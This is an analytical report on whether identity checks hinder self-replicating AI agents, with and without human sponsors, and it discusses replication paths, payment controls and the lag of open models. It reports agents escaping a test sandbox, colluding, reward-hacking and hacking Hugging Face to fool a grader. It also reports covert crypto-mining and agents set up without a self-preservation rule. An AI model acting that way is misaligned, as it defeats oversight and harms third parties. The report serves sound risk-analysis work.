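# Human-sponsored and unsponsored rogue AI agents: do identity checks matter?

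## What an AI agent needs from a human to keep running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by running code, browsing the web, sending messages and sometimes spending money. In autonomous replication, an agent sets up working copies of itself and obtains whatever those copies need to keep running, without continuing human help. Researchers worry about this because a program that runs on many machines and pays its own running costs is hard to switch off.

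Much of what an AI agent needs to keep running comes from businesses that want to know who their customers are. People disagree about how much identity checks hold agents back. Some think the checks hardly matter, since anyone who downloads a model can let it use their name and payment card. Others reply that the agents to worry about are those without a human sponsor, or that the checks also hinder agents that have willing sponsors.

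A sponsor is a person or organisation that knowingly supplies an AI agent with accounts, money, hardware or legal identity. Two agents could run identical software, built on the same open-weights model, and differ in whether they have a sponsor. (An open-weights model is one whose parameters, or "weights", a very large file of numbers produced by training, anyone may download and run.) Suppose a woman in Leeds started the first agent, gave it her cloud account login and payment card number, and knows that it uses both. That agent is sponsored, and would remain so if she stopped giving it instructions but kept paying. The second agent is unsponsored because it escaped from a company's test environment and no human has agreed to support it.

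The usual starting point for working out what an agent needs is a list from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) counts a system as capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, turn money into more computing power, install its weights and supporting software on new machines and improve them, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. The list deliberately leaves out stealing the weights from the developer, so that the threshold would still be meaningful after a leak. An open-weights model is in the same position as a leaked one from the day it is released, because anyone can download its weights.

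The same experiment shows how much a human can end up supplying. The METR researchers built four agents on GPT-4 and an early Claude and gave them twelve tasks. For some of the tasks, they also gave the agents an Amazon cloud account, an account with a telephone service, an email address or a debit card, because the agents often failed to open accounts with web services such as email providers and the researchers wanted to test the other steps too. In this report's terms, METR was the sponsor. The agents managed only the easiest tasks, which is weak evidence of what a 2026 agent could do, but the list of things an agent would need has changed much less.

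| What the agent needs | Sponsored agent | Unsponsored agent | Does a provider tie it to a verified person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloads them | Downloads them | No, if the weights are open |
| Computing power | Uses the sponsor's cloud account | Must find a host that will accept it as a customer | Often, at least through the card that pays; practice varies |
| Model access, if it rents a model | Uses the sponsor's account with the model company | Needs an account of its own | Often, again through the card |
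| Money | Spends the sponsor's, plus any earnings | Spends what it earns or receives | Yes for bank accounts and cards; no for a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Contact details | Uses the sponsor's email and phone | Must register its own | Seldom for email; for phone numbers it depends on the country |
| Legal identity | Acts under the sponsor's name | Has none | Yes: this is what the check verifies |

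The items that require a verified identity mostly involve money. A cloud company that accepts a card relies on the identity check the bank made before issuing it, so one verified account can give an agent access to several services. Cryptocurrency wallets are an exception. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls it, without needing a verified identity. But a wallet helps an agent only if the agent can find sellers who accept cryptocurrency.

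### Copying the weights, or only the files

The row on model access depends on what the agent copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026), by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, describes how an agent could replicate without copying its model's weights, which most early discussion assumed it would have to do. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. The framework is free to download, and the model can be hosted by a company that charges per call.

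Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes an agent defined by ordinary text files, which need no compilation. Some hold standing instructions and notes on tools, and others hold a character description, a memory and daily logs. Whenever a message, a scheduled job or a routine prompt sent about every half hour activates the agent, the framework assembles this material into the text that the model reads. If the files are copied to another server and the framework is started there and connected to a model, a second agent will run with the same character and memories.

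An agent's files are much smaller than the model it runs on. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters fills about one terabyte. Even a megabyte of notes and history is only a millionth of that. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits a second, the megabyte would take about a second to upload, while the terabyte would take more than nine days.

An agent that copies its weights needs powerful hardware to run them, but once it has that hardware it doesn't need a model company. An agent that copies only its files can run on a small, cheap server (some hosts offer one free), but it must buy answers from a model provider for as long as it runs. It therefore needs an account and a means of payment, and the provider can inspect and refuse its requests. eggsyntax describes this greater reliance on outside resources as a drawback of copying only files, and says people could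 intervene through the host, the model provider, the source of funds, or security flaws in the framework. The expected harm from these agents is also smaller, closer to that of computer viruses than to that of an escaped advanced model. eggsyntax credits the idea to RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had already included a version of the scenario.

*persona self replication experiment*, a post from April 2026, suggests that an agent that starts on a rented closed model need not stay with that provider, or with any provider. The experimenters took an "awakened" persona from online communities and fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, to support it. They then had the persona direct its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o, and later to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weights model from a different company. The original persona had difficulty telling the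 transferred versions from itself. Humans set all of this up, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent could arrange such a move unaided.

### What an identity check establishes

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is how a provider establishes which legal person is opening or using an account. Banks developed the practice. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require sellers of computing power to run these checks too, so that officials could see who was developing the most capable models and close gaps in export controls.

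In January 2024 the Department of Commerce took up part of the idea, proposing a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or hold accounts, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's public database of AI policy based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. In *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Haslam (2026) reported in November that the department's export-control bureau had issued an interim rule on remote access to restricted chips in data centres around the world. Both measures concern foreign customers and what they might do with American technology. Neither targets self-copying agents, and neither would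 require the woman in Leeds to provide much beyond her identity.

If she passes, the cloud company knows that a particular person holds the account, but not what software acts for her. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, makes the same point about customer-identification duties in general, which "identify the human and say nothing about the AI agent." A business dealing with a customer's agent may not know whether the customer authorised it, how far that authority goes, or whether it is still the agent the customer configured. In this example, the woman's bank checked her passport years before the agent existed, and pasting her card number into a configuration file does not update that check.

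Payments have the same gap. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, observe that existing checks are designed for a human user who explicitly approves each transaction. Most payment regimes also require that a payment order be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. A sponsored agent can more or less meet this requirement through its sponsor's standing permission. An unsponsored agent has no account holder to give it permission, and if it pays with somebody else's card, any permission it claims is false.

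Several writers want to add a second check, on the agent itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses "know your agent" to mean establishing which agent is acting, for which principal (the person or firm it represents) and with what authority. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a more modest "thin identity", which only links an AI's action to the human behind it, and compares its regulatory function to that of KYC in banking. It also notes that, other things being equal, people would prefer their AIs' actions to be hard to trace back to them.

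*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a Chinese design for such a link. A person proves their identity once to a national identity service, then deliberately registers each new agent without repeating the check. The agent receives a credential showing that it belongs to a verified person, without revealing who. Agents that share the same server software inherit the link. According to the paper, checking the person only once weakens the defence against straw principals, people who lend their identity to an agent that is really somebody else's. Registration would do little to stop a willing sponsor, but it would leave a record of who the sponsor was.

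People often say "identity checks" when they mean one of two other things.

Payment controls are rules that let a bank, card network or platform refuse, flag, limit or reverse a payment. Davidovic and Tourpe's list includes the card issuer's own rules, anti-money-laundering filters, sanctions screening, dispute procedures, and "velocity" checks, which react when payments come too often. KYC checks mostly happen when somebody opens an account, whereas payment controls can act on every transaction. If the agent in Leeds tries to rent forty servers at three in the morning, its sponsor's bank may well block the card until she answers the phone, even though her credentials are excellent. Davidovic and Tourpe warn, however, that fraud systems trained on human habits work badly when software is paying.

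Hosts and model providers can monitor customers' conduct for abuse without knowing who the customers are. A host might notice a server that calls language models around the clock, and a model provider might recognise requests from a known type of agent; eggsyntax recommends that both prepare to do so. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in the automated renting of machines. Such monitoring applies to both sponsored and unsponsored agents. So do CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate humans from programs, although a sponsor can solve one for her agent. When one of METR's agents encountered a CAPTCHA in 2023, the human overseer ended the browsing session, and the agent tried other approaches but did not complete its task.

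Identity friction is the delay, cost or chance of failure that an agent faces because of KYC checks and identity-based payment controls. Monitoring is a separate obstacle. A host that shuts down an agent for sending spam would probably have done so even if the agent had valid identity documents.

### From sponsor-bound to self-sovereign

Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, describe a human sponsor withdrawing gradually, rather than being simply present or absent. They call the end point a self-sovereign agent, a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without needing ongoing human participation. They give it four properties. Operational independence means that it works without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means that it obtains,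 manages and spends enough resources to keep going "without a fixed human sponsor". Persistence means that it can move or copy itself between infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means that it changes its own strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

They arrange the way there in four levels.

A Level 1 agent may carry out long tasks, but its sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end its activity by stopping the process or revoking its credentials.

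At Level 2 the agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected income at least covers its running costs, so the human no longer has to pay. The agent still depends on one host or one identity-gated account for a place to run, and closing that account stops the agent no matter how much money it has.

At Level 3, the agent can rent new machines, copy its keys, instructions and memory to them, and resume work with no human involved. It survives as a group of copies, as long as it makes new ones faster than others can shut them down. The human only does upkeep, such as revising the agent's methods when a platform changes its rules.

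At Level 4 the agent does that itself, testing changes before it adopts them. The human only needs to launch it and give it an objective. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents whose top-level goals come from a developer and stay fixed, so in their model even a fully self-sovereign agent starts with a person who sets its goals.

To move from Level 2 to Level 3, an agent must rent a new machine "without human intervention", which it can do only if a seller will deal with it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no natural-person identity and have trouble using ordinary banks, and answer that a growing number of services accept cryptocurrency. They may be right, but that depends on what those sellers require of their customers, now and in future, rather than on what the agent can do.

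The levels also describe which human help an agent could do without, even if it still uses that help. An agent able to manage alone might keep a sponsor for convenience, and the sponsor might stay for the money. Qu and colleagues sketch three arrangements for handling earnings. Each copy may keep its own wallet and all its earnings; all copies may share one wallet that the developer set up; or each copy may keep a private wallet and pass on part of its surplus, like a tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can still cut the copies off by withdrawing the funds.

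Self-sovereign does not mean rogue. A rogue agent is one acting outside the control of any responsible human, whereas self-sovereignty concerns where an agent's resources come from and whether it can replace them. An incident in July 2026 shows the first without the second. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gone rogue during an evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported. The models acted without any human's approval. But their weights stayed on OpenAI's own machines, OpenAI paid for the electricity, and its staff could have cut them off. Conversely, an agent might earn its keep and move between hosts while an owner keeps a working means of recalling it. That agent would have most of what Qu and colleagues describe without being rogue. (Some people reserve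 "rogue" for agents that do harm or break the law. On that usage, even an ownerless agent that did honest paid work would not qualify.)

### Degrees of sponsorship

Real cases will often be less clear-cut than those of the woman in Leeds and the escapee. The cases below are in order of how much the human knows and intends.

A directing owner launches the agent, pays for it and tells it what to do. In a harmless example from eggsyntax, Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a cloud host. While she sleeps, BobClaw rents a server with her credentials, installs the framework, copies its files across and starts the second instance. It uses only her accounts and does only what she asked.

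A negligent owner supplies the same things but does not monitor how the agent uses them. Suppose Alice never asked BobClaw to copy itself, but gave it her card number for an errand or left a browser logged in to a payment account. BobClaw copies itself anyway and pays for the copies with her money, and she does not notice the charges because she does not read her statements.

In launch-and-detach, a sponsor starts an agent with some resources and then stops directing or supporting it. A sponsor can do this deliberately. eggsyntax points to the Automaton project, whose creator thinks it would be exciting to build and release self-replicating agents, and others have voiced similar plans.

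A hired helper joins later, for pay, knowing that the customer is an agent. For example, a contractor might take a fee to rent equipment for the agent under the contractor's own name. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, an existing platform where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world.

A helper can also be deceived into doing the same work. For example, a freelancer might set up a phone line and a postal address for a small company's founder, whom the freelancer knows only through text messages, without realizing that the founder is an AI agent.

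An unwitting account holder is someone whose account the agent uses without permission. METR tested part of this in 2023 by asking agents to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had consented to the test, and the researchers intercepted the messages. One GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name.

A fully self-sovereign agent would have no human supporting it. It would fund itself from its own earnings and run on machines whose owner never asked for a name. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no such agent yet existed.

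An agent is sponsored if at least one of the humans supporting it knows what they are supporting. Owners and hired helpers are sponsors, but deceived freelancers and victims of stolen logins are not. An agent that relies only on such people is unsponsored, even if its accounts are in human names. The negligent owner is the hardest case. Alice knowingly gave BobClaw a card, so BobClaw counts as sponsored, but she never agreed to support a growing number of copies and would probably cancel the card if she found out.

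A KYC check divides these cases differently, by whether a real, verified person is behind the account. It can find one in every case except the last. The directing owner and the deceived freelancer both pass, and the student passed when opening the account, long before anyone else used it.

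## The case that a willing owner makes identity checks irrelevant

A KYC check looks for a real, verified person, and an agent with an owner has one. (An owner is a sponsor who also launched the agent.) Some people conclude that identity checks will make little difference to when autonomous replication first happens. The argument has four premises:

1. An ordinary legal person can obtain everything that an agent built on an open-weights model needs to start.
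2. An identity check verifies the customer, so an owner passes it honestly.
3. Among the many people able to launch such an agent, at least one is willing.
4. A forecast of the first occurrence needs only one success.

Therefore identity checks hardly delay the first occurrence.

The conclusion is only about when rogue agents will appear, so the argument holds even if checks make them rarer or make their owners easier to trace and punish. Qu and colleagues reason similarly about control by cloud companies, platforms and governments, which they expect to affect how common self-sovereign agents become but not whether they exist.

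### What an owner can supply

Private individuals can start agents, and they keep doing so. On 2 February 2026 an anonymous backer gave an agent a rented server, a copy of the OpenClaw framework and about ten dollars in cryptocurrency, and told it to cover its own costs or eventually shut down. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), a post written in the agent's name, reports no revenue after twelve days. An agent that works around the clock costs more, but many people could still afford one. Qu and colleagues cite about a dollar an hour for one model, MiniMax M2.5, in some configurations, or about $24 a day. Anyone with a bank card can buy all this under their own name.

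That agent ran on Claude, a closed model, as do many others like it, so its case is better evidence about owners than about open weights. An owner who preferred an open model would have to pay a company to host it or rent hardware large enough to run it, and ordinary customers can do either.

Payment companies now sell products designed to let an agent spend its owner's money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point to work by Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, and to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google and a group of payment companies introduced in 2025.

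The card-based products all work in roughly the same way. The owner registers a card and proves to the issuing bank that it is hers, for example by approving a prompt on her phone. The card network then issues a token, a substitute for the card number that only this agent can use, usually within limits the owner sets. When the agent buys something, the shop sends the token through the network, which matches it to the real card, and the bank approves or refuses the payment. AP2 adds a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the owner authorised, which the shop and the bank can verify. As with any card payment, the shop relies on the bank's earlier identity check.

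Many people do something cruder, such as giving an agent a card with a low limit or asking it to text them before it spends anything. A host of the daily technology talk show TBPN described these practices in the episode *SaaSpocalypse Cancelled, Palantir’s $17M Jet Bill, WBD x Netflix Latest* (2026) and compared them to the way companies issue cards to employees.

These arrangements protect the owner from the agent by letting her cap its spending, read the record and cancel the token. They do much less to protect anyone else from an owner who wants the agent to spread, because the token and the mandate certify that she authorised what it is doing. The bank may still block a purchase that looks odd, even though she has proved who she is.

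### How many willing people it takes

The premise that somebody will be willing depends on many people being able to launch such an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people are able to and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being willing. The expected number of launches is then 10. If these people decide independently, the chance that nobody launches an agent is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if willingness were ten times rarer, the expected number would be one and the chance of at least one launch would be about 63%.

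This near-certainty depends on the 1-in-10,000 figure, which nobody knows. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The expected number of launches is still about five, but the chance of no launch is almost 50%, because in the second case there is hardly anyone to do it. If the doubt is about whether anyone would want to launch such an agent, evidence of actual willingness supports the conclusion that someone will much more than a larger pool of able people does.

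### Who has been willing so far

Some of that evidence is hearsay, though from a well-placed source. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reports in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents deliberately. He says some regard the release as a kind of performance art, while others are fanatically committed to the idea that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. Ball doesn't name them or say how many there are, and people who announce such plans often don't carry them out. Still, if one writer has met several, a rate of 1 in 10 million looks too low.

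#### Automaton

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen, the founder of a company called Conway Research, announced on X that he had created an AI able to cover its own costs, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) quotes the post in full. Wen called the software the Automaton and gave its code away.

According to the project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program generates a cryptocurrency wallet when someone first runs it and asks for a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", the creator's opening instruction. It then runs in a loop, thinking, acting and observing the result, while a background process monitors its balance. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can copy itself by renting a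 new virtual machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing a prompt for the copy, which it then leaves to run. The code also includes a fixed "constitution" that forbids harm, fraud and spam and tells the agent to accept its own end rather than cause harm.

According to the same documentation, no human operator is required, but people are still involved. The creator writes the first prompt, has the right to audit every change the agent makes to itself, and can top up its balance with a single command. The models on offer included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, whose owners can refuse customers. The agents ran on Conway Cloud, a service that sold servers and model access for stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency) and, as Christopher describes it, required no account or KYC check. Anyone could copy the Automaton's code. Conway Cloud, however, was closed-source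 and was the company's main commercial product, according to an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX.

Wen paid for much of that service. He told TBPN that he had spent some of his fellowship money on servers and was now maxing out his personal credit cards. He said he would load a few thousand dollars and the agents would use it up within about ten minutes. Earlier in the interview, he had dismissed the idea of giving an agent a credit card, because an agent that depends on a human's card to act still needs permission. His own project still relied on a human's cards, but indirectly. The agents needed no verified identity to deal with Conway Cloud, and Wen's cards helped pay for the machines behind it.

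The illustrative sum in the willing-owner argument assumes that each willing person launches one agent, but a willing person who resells computing power can support thousands. But if those agents all rely on one person's credit limit, they will all stop if that person stops supporting them.

It is less clear what became of the agents. *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026), a PANews article, reports that more than 18,000 agents were registered within days. Enthusiasts launched a cryptocurrency under the Conway name, which briefly reached a total value above $11 million and then fell sharply. Registering was easy and one person could register many agents, so the agents may have had fewer than 18,000 owners, and the registration count doesn't show how many agents kept running. Christopher wrote at the time that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could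 deliver at any meaningful scale. At least one agent seems to have lasted nearly ten days. *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), a post in the voice of an agent named Fortune Cat, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. There seems to be no independent count of how many agents lasted longer than that or covered their costs.

#### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain on which much of this activity depends, replied to Wen within two days. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that his reply began, "Bro, this is wrong." He objected mainly to lengthening what he called the feedback distance between humans and AIs. When a person often checks and corrects an AI's output, mistakes stay small. An agent that runs for weeks on its own money gets fewer corrections and can drift further from anything people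 want. Buterin thought the result for now would be "slop", content that solves nobody's problem. In Nancy's paraphrase, he added that once AI is powerful enough to be truly dangerous, lengthening the feedback distance maximises the risk of an irreversible outcome that even its builders would regret.

He also doubted that the agents were sovereign, since they relied on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That fairly described the Automaton in February 2026, but an owner can avoid this dependence by choosing an open-weights model. The Automaton's list of models included one, Kimi K2.5.

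Buterin's main point is a reason not to launch such agents. It doesn't conflict with the argument from the willing owner, which depends only on somebody launching one anyway. Buterin is one of the most respected people in the field, yet even after he objected in public, others in it didn't agree that the project was a mistake. Nader Dabit, a well-known developer in the same field, answered that the industry needed more experiments of this kind, even ones that fail, and Christopher thought both men had a point.

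#### Truth Terminal and OpenLife

An earlier case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Marino and Juels describe how it promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT until the GOAT in its wallet was worth more than $1 million. Its creator, Andy Ayrey of New Zealand, has looked after the wallet, screened posts and sought a legal body that could hold the agent's assets. Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal as a partial form of self-sovereign agent that a developer built to earn revenue. The case shows that a person will lend an agent their name and a great deal of attention, but Ayrey never gave up control, and the chatbot does not copy itself.

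Some researchers sponsor agents to study them. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a team from Japanese companies and universities, including the University of Tokyo, released six agents onto the internet to study whether software could show some of the behaviour of living things. The agents had no task except to keep going on a fixed monthly budget. The team also removed or reversed several of OpenClaw's default instructions, including one against self-preservation. Because an agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet by itself, the researchers created the accounts, and they also repaired failures. By mid-June 2026 the experiment had run for about twelve weeks. The team is cautious about releasing its full code because it fears misuse.

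This evidence makes it hard to doubt that people will launch agents meant to stay in operation and lend them accounts and money. There is much less evidence that people will give up control of such agents. Wen came closest by giving away software designed to replicate, but even he left the creator with audit rights. The evidence that some people want no control at all is mostly what Ball heard.

### If few of the willing are competent or persistent

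A willing owner also needs an agent that works, and somebody has to keep paying for it until it can manage alone. The expected number of successes is the number of able people, times the share who are willing, times the share of those who are competent enough to build an agent that could replicate, times the share of those who persist. The table starts from the ten willing people above, and its percentages are also illustrative.

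| Competent, among the willing | Persistent, among the competent | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 0.02 | 2% |

Two modest-looking reductions are enough to make a near-certain outcome unlikely. The argument therefore holds only if there are many more than ten willing people, or if the willing people are fairly good at this and persistent.

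Competence may be the smaller problem, because one capable programmer can make thousands of other people competent enough. A person who could never have written the Automaton could install it with a few commands, and anyone who improves the code can share the improvement.

Persistence doesn't spread like that, and agents' record of staying active has been poor so far. *Network Post-Mortem* (thoth, 2026), written in the voice of an agent, lists five agents connected with one network in February 2026. One had stopped after three cycles, another had stopped when its operator did, two gave no sign of life, and only thoth was still running. The post attributes this to the agents' dependence on operators, who pay for the computing and keep the scheduled jobs going. On a platform where users pay a deposit to keep an agent alive, build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped. They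 usually stopped because the deposit ran out, but some are marked "user killed", including one that had run for only seven cycles.

These were mostly hobby projects, and a hobbyist losing interest after two weeks is little evidence of how a committed backer would behave. The OpenLife team kept going for months at a loss. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog by samiopenlife in the voice of one of the team's agents, describes a budget of $30 a day. The researchers had a reason to pay that did not depend on the agent's income, and a rich backer might too. At the same rate, a gift of $100,000 would keep one agent running for about nine years with no further attention from the donor. It would keep a hundred copies running for only 33 days, so an agent that replicates would soon need income, however patient its owner was.

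The table also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. Most owners use the same few models and frameworks, so if current models lack an ability that replication requires, a hundred launches would fail for the same reason as ten. This weakens any estimate that assumes independence, but it does little to strengthen the case for identity checks. If owners are already trying and failing because they need a better model, the first success will probably come soon after that model is released, and its timing will depend on the release rather than on any check.

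### Would an owner give up control?

A different objection is that owners have little to gain from giving up control of their agents. An owner who wants to make money from an agent needs to be able to recall it, both to correct it when it wastes funds and to collect its earnings. An owner who thinks this through will therefore keep control of the agent's funds and the ability to recall it, and an agent that its owner can recall is not rogue.

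Qu and colleagues reply that the objection misidentifies the source of a profit-seeking developer's risks. They argue that platforms cause most of the disruption to deployed agents by suspending accounts, limiting requests and changing their rules. An agent that depends less on any one platform is harder to disrupt, so it should earn more over time, which gives its developer a commercial reason to make it more self-sovereign.

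That answers only half of the objection. A developer can make an agent independent of platforms and still control it, by spreading it over several hosts while keeping the key to its wallet. Qu and colleagues themselves expect that the first arrangements to appear will be those that pay the developer. The profit motive is therefore a good reason to expect owner-backed agents that replicate, but a weak reason to expect owners to give up control of them.

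Qu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have other motives for giving up control of their agents, such as releasing them with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, in a way that makes it hard to tell who built them. They compare this to Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU, which all began as experiments rather than businesses. The comparison supports the claim about motives, since people do release important things for no money, but it gives less support to the idea that released agents would have no sponsors. Bitcoin's inventor did vanish, but Bitcoin survived because thousands of people chose to run it on their own machines. A released agent that attracted such supporters would have new sponsors.

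Qu and colleagues also think that legal risk may not do much to deter people who act out of curiosity, ideology or malice, especially when a launch is cheap. Ball's acquaintances fit this description. They would not see the loss of control as a drawback, because it is what they want.

Some owners will lose control of their agents without choosing to. Marino and Juels mention an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde, which meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Neither agent replicated, but both had human backers who supplied serious resources and didn't watch closely enough. The argument requires only one success, which could come from a careless owner's agent as well as a determined owner's.

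### From a launch to a date

How much identity checks delay the first success depends on how often sponsored agents would succeed compared with unsponsored ones. If successes arrive at a steady average rate, the expected wait for the first is one divided by that rate. Suppose sponsored agents would succeed twice a year and unsponsored agents once every ten years. With no checks, the combined rate is 2.1 a year and the expected wait is 5.7 months. If checks stop every unsponsored agent but no sponsored ones, the wait rises to six months, a delay of about nine days.

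The result is very different if willing owners are rare, clumsy or quick to give up. If sponsored agents succeed only once in twenty years, and unsponsored agents still succeed once in ten, the expected wait is almost seven years without checks and twenty years with them. So the argument holds only if sponsored successes are much more frequent than unsponsored ones, and the existence of one willing person doesn't establish that.

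The argument also assumes that identity checks don't hinder sponsored agents. If friction from the checks halved these agents' success rate in the first example, from two a year to one, the expected wait would double from six months to a year, even if every owner passed every check. And a forecaster who doesn't count an agent as autonomous while it relies on its owner's accounts would have to date its autonomy from the later point when it first manages without them.

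## The case that agents without owners matter most

In the earlier example, sponsored agents succeeded twenty times as often as unsponsored ones, and checks that stopped only the unsponsored agents delayed the first success by about nine days. A supporter of the checks can accept that figure and still object that it doesn't reflect how much damage each success does. If the average success by an unsponsored agent did more than twenty times as much damage as the average success by a sponsored one, the checks would prevent most of the harm while hardly delaying the first success.

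There are three reasons to expect a large difference. The strongest models have closed weights, so no outsider can give an agent its own copy of one. A model that escapes may pursue goals nobody chose. And an escaped agent has no owner who could switch it off or be held liable in court.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Outsiders who back agents running on closed models have to rent those models from companies that can cut them off. To give an agent its own copy of the weights, an outsider must use an open model or steal a closed one. So unless someone steals a leading model, the first independent copy of one will be a copy that escaped.

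How much this matters depends on how much weaker the open models are. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as the open one. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December, using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

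On different tests, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and compared it to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for skill at attacking computer systems. Barry gives Epoch AI's result for the open model GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on short tasks and on long simulated attacks on a company network.

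| What the test covered | Who measured it | Date | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, best American open model | Raschka | December 2026 | 6 months |
| General ability, average for the year so far | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills overall | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
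| Long simulated cyberattacks | AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |

There is no clear trend. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber ability through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up there. In general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. AISI found a similar pattern in 2025, with a gap of four months on a general index and up to eight on a measure of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that developers behind the leaders may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open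 models may struggle more with long tasks. Replication is a long and partly technical task, so six or seven months is probably a better guide than three.

Even that understates the relevant lead, because these comparisons count only publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a model can escape before its release. If a company works with a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models take seven more months to match it, outsiders get that level of ability ten months after the model could first have escaped.

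### Goals nobody chose

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the activity came from the other, a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

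Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

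Because of a mistake in the test, many of these agents had impossible tasks. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task without doing it. But they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained this way, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about, so they could have submitted their false answers without the attack.

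OpenAI attributed this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its reward in a way its trainers never intended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On this account, the agents came up with their own methods for reaching a goal that humans had set, a high score.

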